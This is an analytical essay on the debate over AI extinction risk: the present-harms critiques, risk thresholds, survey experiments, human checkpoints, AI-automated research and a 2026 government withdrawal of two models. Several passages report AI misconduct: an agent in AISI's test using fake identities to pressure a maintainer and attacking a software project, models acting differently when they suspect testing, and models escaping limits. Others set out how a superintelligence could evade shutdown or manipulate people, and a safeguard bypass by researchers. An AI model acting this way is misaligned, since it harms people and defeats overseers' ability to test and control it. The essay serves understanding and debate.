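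Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI put them in the same situation, which supports LeCun's belief that engineers can make AI safer step by step. But these models also said more often that they were being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the runs where it thinks nobody is watching, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, the testers would see attacks in only 2%, even though its behaviour outside tests had not improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks.

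## The Nature editorial and the objection that distant risks distract from present harms

Some critics thought that the argument about extinction was harmful in itself, because it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Four of them had compared a language model to a parrot that strings words together without knowing what they mean, in a 2021 paper that the pause letter cited. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (31 March 2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues accused the letter's signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype".

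They wrote that the letter ignored three kinds of harm. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that enriched a few. Synthetic text and images were spreading prejudice and making reliable information harder to find. Power was becoming concentrated among very few people. This criticism was a little unfair, because the letter's first question was about propaganda and it proposed watermarks, which they supported. They also objected to how the signatories assigned blame, because talk of powerful digital minds makes it sound as if machines act by themselves, when people choose to build and use them. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products produce.

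Gebru and her co-authors traced the fear of extinction to longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is one of our most important moral duties, because far more people may live then than now. Many people who worried about AI did hold this view, but anyone who thinks AI might kill the eight billion people alive today has reason enough to worry without it. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's three co-authors (and not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate), said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

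In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by urging people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". In the week after the Munk Debate, the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors gave two main reasons. They argued that doomsday talk encouraged countries to race each other in AI, including AI weapons, and that this race brought technology companies investment and weakened the case for regulating them. They also argued that such talk let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules. The editors wanted that discussion to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them.

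Alex Hanna, who works with Gebru, and Emily Bender, one of the four, put the case bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer any question with a stock phrase, and denied that the models could reason. They also accused companies of producing "junk science" that nobody else could check and that people worried about extinction then cited as evidence.

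These critics claimed both that existential risk is too speculative to deserve attention and that attention to it takes attention away from present harms. The two claims are easy to confuse. Attention to an imaginary danger is wasted even when it takes nothing from other causes, while a real danger may deserve attention even if other causes then receive less.

### What the present harms look like

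Hanna and Bender began their list with wrongful arrests. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old Tennessee woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police suspected her of bank thefts in North Dakota, allegedly because facial recognition software had matched her to the thief. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reported that she spent six months in detention and is suing for $10 million. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

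Even very accurate software can cause such mistakes when police search a large collection of photographs. Suppose a database holds ten million faces, and the software wrongly matches an innocent person only once in a million comparisons. A search will produce about ten false matches. If the thief is in the database and the software finds him, each of the eleven matches has about a 9% chance of being the right one. If he is not in the database, every match is wrong. A match can give detectives a lead, but they need other evidence before they arrest anybody.

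The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy that said this, according to Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing one of its detectives. Police arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed the lawsuit to continue. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". If Osorio's account is right, the department had already recognised the danger and written a sensible rule, but a detective did not follow it.

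Another harm has become much more prominent since 2023. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, and their parents sued the chatbots' makers. A chatbot that is always available and inclined to agree can be dangerous for someone in distress, although one case cannot show how much the chatbot contributed.

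The workers who read harmful material so that chatbots will avoid it can suffer too, whether or not a model ever becomes intelligent. Gebru and her co-authors mentioned some who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and Hanna and Bender described the work as repetitive and often traumatic.

### How likely does a disaster have to be?

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to Nature within weeks. In *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), they argued that it was absurd to assume people could not worry about two things at once. They also pointed out that the dangers are connected. If software designed to keep people on their phones damages their mental health, society will be less able to cope with every other threat. Nature later printed a short letter from them. Connelly ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Price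 had been its academic director, so the editorial had dismissed the subject their own institution studied.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, developed the argument into a general rule, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. The rule follows from ordinary reasoning about costs. If a danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, a precaution that removes it is worth a cost *C* whenever

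*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose taking a precaution is as bad as losing 80 lives. It is worth taking against a danger to 8,000 people only if the probability of the danger is above one in 100, but a probability above one in 100 million is enough if the danger is to all eight billion people.

Price's main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA managers pressured the engineers' employer, which overruled them. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in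 68.

Price thought AI should meet a much stricter standard, and suggested commercial aviation's. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 12 million per flight, which he rounded to one in ten million. He called this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even at that level, the expected number of deaths in a population of eight billion would be 800.

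The comparison is cruder than Price acknowledged. The airline figure is the risk of a single flight, and people take that risk millions of times a year. It is unclear whether the equivalent for AI is one training run, one company's product or the whole technology. But his argument would still hold if the acceptable risk were a thousand times higher, at one in 10,000, because most worried experts believed the risk from AI was far greater than that.

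Price also drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas to argue that the burden of proof is heavier for the side whose error would do more damage. Hospitals test many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one patient who is having a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts, by contrast, acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price argued that Nature's editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be sure enough that AI would not cause a catastrophe, though he did not claim to know that it would. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted the editorial's headline in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), also complained that it dismissed the danger without engaging with the arguments.

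One objection is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Price answered that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people often have to act on experts' rough judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but the engineers' judgement was better informed because, as Price admitted, they had worked on the system whose failure they predicted, while nobody has built a superintelligence.

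A more awkward objection is that his rule might forbid almost anything, since anyone could stop any invention by claiming that it had a tiny chance of destroying the world. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a later version by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with an enormous reward by magic. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

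Price replied that we should rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the problem doesn't arise for AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". His evidence for these probabilities was a 2021 survey of people who mostly worked on such risks already and were therefore likely to give high figures. But *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a median of 5% from a survey of machine learning researchers, which is 500,000 times Price's airline figure. Even if that median were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be too large to ignore by his standard.

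The rule has another limit, because either choice in a decision could lead to catastrophe. Someone could argue that slower research has a small chance of leaving us without the AI that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. That possibility also meets the rule's very low threshold, so under the rule both dangers deserve investigation, but we cannot use it to judge which is greater or to decide what to do first. As Lazar and colleagues had argued in May, a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and a continuing pandemic and the danger of nuclear war over Ukraine were already urgent. Price made a good case against dismissing talk of extinction as fearmongering, but a critic could accept it and still want most of the money to go to present harms.

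The claim that the danger was purely speculative has also become harder to defend. Hanna and Bender were right that outsiders could not check many of the companies' results in 2023, but they were wrong about the limits of language models, which have since helped prove famous theorems. Some of the behaviour that critics called imaginary has now happened. In 2026, during AISI's test, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. The maintainer was a real person, so the line between present harms and the problem of control is less clear than the critics supposed, though none of this shows that extinction is likely.

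### Does one fear crowd out another?

Swoboda and his co-authors reconstructed the distraction objection as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects.
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
   - AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate their proposals on AI that may exist one day.
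2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

They doubted every part of the first premise. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction. Executives were already powerful, and those in industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. In early 2024, Google withdrew an image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which the company's chief executive called "unacceptable". As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) in the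 same year that he vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophes.

This is a fair reply to the argument as Swoboda and his colleagues set it out, but their version requires all four effects, which makes the critics' task harder than necessary. A critic who believed only that executives had gained influence over new laws would still have an argument. Swoboda and his colleagues also conceded that there could be some distraction. For example, a regulator who cares about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

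The objection assumes that attention to AI is fixed, so that one subject gains only what another loses. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, pointed out that concern about one danger may instead make people more interested in AI's effects in general. Suppose that newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 90 of them about present harms. After some frightening open letters, they publish 250, 150 of them about present harms. Present harms now get two-thirds more coverage than before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 60%, so a researcher who studies bias may well feel that extinction is displacing her subject.

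Häggström also noticed that the demands for silence came mostly from one side. He had expected both camps to tell each other to be quiet, but people worried about extinction rarely objected to work on bias or privacy. He acknowledged that his own sympathies were with them. Another reason for the difference is that their subject was suddenly front-page news, so they had less cause to complain.

Swoboda and his colleagues relied partly on a 2023 check by the researcher Grunewald, who looked at laws, funding and internet searches after that spring's warnings. In October, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of very powerful models. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased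 AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

Searches for Gebru, Bender and organisations that study present harms mostly held steady or increased. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of interest in AI generally. For most subjects he found little or no effect, but interest in copyright was lower than his model would otherwise predict. So if there was any distraction, it may have affected the artists and writers whose work companies had used.

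Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the side worried about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak. ChatGPT increased interest in everything about AI, and nobody can know whether present harms would have received even more attention without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so a change in their priorities might not have been visible by the end of 2023. Later events fit his conclusion in one respect. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 ended both its measures against bias and its reporting rules for the most powerful models, so both groups of critics lost to people who wanted less regulation of any kind.

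### An experiment with 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

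In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

All participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was likely to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Because people might consider both likelihood and seriousness when answering this, Study 2 had separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

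The table shows the effects of the headlines about existential risk. A result is usually considered unlikely to be due to chance if its adjusted *P* value is below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three tests would be expected to pass the unadjusted standard by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted *P* |
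|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
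| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In Study 1, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 3, all the groups considered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs more likely than existential ones. Häggström describes an earlier experiment by Friedrich with a similar result, in which people who had first read about AI safety showed more support for dealing with present problems.

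In Study 2, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The distraction objection predicts such a drop, because bias may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of the world. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is still some evidence for the objection. Study 3, which was larger, gives a better reason to doubt it. The published figures imply that the true effect in that study probably lay between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

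People rated the impact of existential catastrophes and immediate harms about the same, although human extinction would be worse than biased software. Perhaps they gave every serious problem a high score, in which case the ratings would show little change even if their priorities shifted.

A larger limit is that the participants could rate every danger as serious without having to choose among them. A legislator with time for one bill this year, or a foundation with one grant left, does have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, which cannot show how years of warnings affected legislators' time or research funders' budgets. Nature's editors had been worried mainly about who influenced policy. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically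 occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

### Which warnings move people?

A later American survey did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and repeated this 15 times.

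Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, and existential risk had the lowest average score, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Each theme had only three messages, and mental health scored low mainly because of one unpopular message about AI as a therapist, so the exact order is uncertain. The method also compares messages only with each other, so the theme that came last could still have persuaded people who saw nothing else.

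Internet searches followed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose noticeably during the news coverage of Adam Raine's death.

If warnings of extinction hardly move the public, they are unlikely to have distracted it from present harms. But they could still have influenced the much smaller number of people who write laws or hand out money. A longer presentation can strongly affect an interested audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. This audience had chosen to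 come and was already very worried, so its response is weak evidence about the public, and the paper does not report whether concern about present harms fell.

Trippenbach and his colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want to prevent catastrophes as well as everyday harm, so their finding was inconvenient for people who want to campaign on extinction. They advised campaigners to start with jobs and children, and to ask for rules that would also help against greater dangers, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admitted that politicians might stop at measures such as age limits for chatbots.

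Their plan works only where the two kinds of danger have the same remedy. A company that must test a chatbot before selling it can check both how it talks to a distressed teenager and whether it helps people make weapons. But a limit on training runs would not have kept Lipps out of jail, and a ban on arrests based only on a facial recognition match would do nothing to control a superintelligence. Campaigners and legislators still have to decide how to divide their time between measures like these.

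## The Noema essay and the objection that people could step in before disaster

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema on 18 July 2023, argued that people would have many chances to step in before a disaster, because even a superintelligence with the wrong goals would need electricity, chips and somebody to repair them. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio had founded, wrote the essay with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They thought extinction too unlikely to be a global priority, but they did not rule it out and wanted some research on it to continue.

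### What a superintelligence would need from people

The four first disputed the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Humans have done this, but in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues wrote that one species destroys another by competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment. They argued that AI could do none of these by itself.

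The Noema essay argued that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably realise this and try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centre construction, and all the logistics connecting them. The essay also argued that AI cannot hunt people unless someone gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. It held that AI's carbon emissions were tiny compared with those of construction and transport, and that people decide how many data centres to build. Full automation and autonomous weapons would both take a long time to develop, the essay argued, and people could stop at each stage.

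This argument uses instrumental convergence against the people who usually rely on it, because a machine that seeks to survive and needs people to do so has a reason to keep them alive. But it has that reason only while it needs people, and only for the people it needs. If 100 million workers could keep the power plants and chip factories running, the machine would have no such reason to keep the other 7.9 billion people alive. People depend on cattle too, and have kept them from dying out without giving them any say in their future. Dependence also wouldn't protect anyone from a machine that doesn't need to survive after people are gone, such as one obeying a person who wants everybody dead.

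A superintelligence might also persuade people to build what it needed. The essay proposed countering this by teaching people about AI and developing software against manipulation, as companies already do against phishing, the fake messages thieves use to steal passwords. People can resist manipulation by AI, as the software maintainer in AISI's 2026 test did. But phishing still works often enough to be worth the thieves' time, and a superintelligence would be far more persuasive.

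Richards and his co-authors also compared the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. The comparison does not refute Price's calculation, which used a finite loss of eight billion lives. They also argued that most AI researchers must consider the risk of extinction remote, since they would not want to stop all AI research. But researchers could also want to continue because their rivals would continue anyway.

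### Five places to stop

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made the same objection. Swoboda and colleagues quote his advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, although he had malicious users in mind more than a superintelligence.

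Swoboda and his co-authors combined these versions into one argument. A dangerous superintelligence could arise only after several checkpoints, people could intervene at any of them, and so people are able to prevent the disaster. They list five checkpoints:

1. building a superintelligence, or not building it
2. giving up control of the resources it needs
3. developing a fully automated economy
4. giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
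5. shutting it down if it becomes a threat

If the Noema essay is right about these opportunities, Yudkowsky's warning that humanity gets only one try leaves out many earlier decisions. The checkpoints give more protection if they fail for separate reasons. If each had an even chance of stopping a disaster, independently of the rest, only one dangerous project in 32 would get past all five. But if there were a one in five chance that rivalry made governments and companies ignore every checkpoint, at least 20% of dangerous projects would get through, however well the checkpoints worked the rest of the time.

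Swoboda and colleagues had little faith in the last four, because they assumed that a superintelligence would already exist by then. It could earn money on the financial markets, invent people to sway public opinion, and hack into military networks. It could also hide copies of itself in many places, or become so deeply embedded in banks and power grids that switching it off would cause chaos. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence comes first. But companies could automate much of the economy, and armies could hand over weapons, while AI was still weak enough to control, and Richards and his co-authors were relying on people to step in at those earlier decisions.

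Swoboda and his colleagues thought the first checkpoint was more promising, but they doubted that people would use it. Developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, even though new abilities can appear unexpectedly and tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but false explanations. They would then have to agree on the danger and keep to that agreement while competing for profit. The pause letter was an attempt to use this checkpoint, but no leading laboratory joined. OpenAI did pause in 2026, but only after its models had escaped their limits.

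### Who builds the next model

Pinker's advice is easiest to follow if someone decides at a specific point to build a superintelligence, but the leading companies are gradually handing the work of building AI over to AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company adopted before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The share passed 90% in September, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's (2026) account of a filing for Anthropic's share sale. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, though engineers still had to approve it (EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026)).

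Research speeds up less than code output grows. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company said the real gain was smaller. Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour task writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The task now takes 5 + 5/8 hours, or about 5.6, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, she would work only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

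Estimates of the actual gain vary. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that the extra code was as good as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Both estimates could be right, because more productive researchers may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

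AI is also taking over parts of the research itself. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had agents study how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

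People still choose better research directions than models do, at least when they are thinking well. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had the better idea 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So human judgement is still a check on the work, but it covers less of it each year.

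Checking that work is becoming harder. In August, about 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. People cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so another Claude now reads every proposed change.

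People also might not agree that they had reached a dangerous stage. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A company could therefore pass the checkpoint while its staff and outside reviewers were still arguing about where the checkpoint was.

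Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause and expects it would join one if its rivals verifiably did the same. But it warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It also warned that any agreement would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

### Chips, factories, weapons and the off switch

As in 2023, people control the resources that AI needs. They build the power plants and data centres, and AI still cannot maintain itself. But controlling the hardware gives them less control over AI than it seems to. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A freeze on new chips would slow the growth in agent capacity but not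 end it.

The Noema argument is strongest on full automation of the economy, which is still a long way off. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Automation is moving much faster in software. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of proposed changes in September, compared with 17% in March (EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026)). Richards and his colleagues expected robots to lag behind. Anthropic also thinks factories would not change immediately if AI began designing its own successors, though it suspects that robotics might soon follow. Full automation is a difficult checkpoint because nobody will ever vote on it, and it would come from millions of separate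 purchases that each made sense to the buyer.

There has already been a dispute over the weapons checkpoint. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that early in 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The dispute was not about weapons of mass destruction, so it fell well short of what the Noema authors feared most. But they expected people to do everything they could to stop governments from building such weapons, and in this case a government punished a company for setting a much milder limit.

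Schmidt's off switch works only while a model runs on its developer's own computers. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control at that moment.

### The government withdraws two models

In June 2026 the United States government forced a leading model off the market. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which companies would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

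A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners who defend computer systems. The company had declined officials' request to hold back, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

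At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by cutting off every customer. It could not check its users' nationality as they logged in.

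Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It still trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

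This is good evidence for Schmidt's view of present-day AI. Three days after the release, officials found what they believed was a danger, and that evening the company switched off a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The episode also weakens the argument that competition will always prevent people from acting. Anthropic obeyed an order after refusing a request. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials agreed, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Swoboda and his colleagues had inferred from the failure of the pause letter that companies would not stop when it mattered, but a government can force them to stop.

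The episode is less reassuring about whether people would recognise the right danger. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the government withdrew Fable for something that weaker models on the market could also do. Then, within a month of its return, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's test. The June dispute had been about what users could make the model do, not what it might do on its own to finish a task, and checks offer little protection against a danger that nobody doing them is looking for. AISI had switched off some of the safeguards, so the attack does not mean the new filter failed.

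There was also no agreement on what should trigger a withdrawal. The administration finished its framework in August and kept it secret. In September the group Protect Democracy sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the public still did not know which models it covered. The government was already fighting Anthropic over military uses, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had acted out of caution or spite. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases.

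Pressure to lift the controls came quickly. While they were still in force, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory. Bove thought that Anthropic's planned share sale gave it a strong reason to make peace with the government. The withdrawal restricted access to two finished models for 19 days but did not stop work on the next one.

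The models also did nothing to resist. Anthropic controlled the computers and wanted to obey the law, so it could end access in an evening. Swoboda and his colleagues were worried about a machine that would expect such an order and copy itself elsewhere before the order came.

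## Surveys and forecasts: how likely did experts think catastrophe was?

On 24 March 2023, two days after the date on the pause letter, the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* by Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023). They wrote that over 700 leading researchers had taken part in a survey in 2022, and that half of them had put the chance of human extinction from AI, or something equally bad, at 10% or more. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had given it a 10% chance of crashing. By late May, Bloomberg, Vox, The Economist and Politico had all cited the same survey.

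### Where the 10% came from

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, the group gave most questions to only a random subset of participants.

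Three of the questions concerned extinction. One asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 149 people answered it, and their median answer was 5%. Another 162 people estimated the probability that the same outcome would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median answer was 10%.

Nearly all participants received the remaining question. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of human-level AI. They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the participants, 48% gave the worst outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

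Harari and his co-authors used the wording of a question that a few hundred people saw, but gave the size of the whole survey. Half of the 162 people who answered that question, which was about a loss of control, said 10% or more, while the median for the more general question about extinction was 5%. AI Impacts chose the groups at random, so the small number of answers matters less than it might seem. With 162 people, chance would usually move a result of 50% by no more than about eight percentage points.

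The comparison with a plane is more misleading. Aircraft engineers can study thousands of flights and the causes of past crashes, but AI forecasters have no such record. The question about extinction also set no time limit, whereas a passenger's risk concerns a single flight. Finally, the participants gave "extremely good" outcomes an average probability of 24%, against 14% for extremely bad ones, and a flight has no comparable potential benefit.

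### The larger survey

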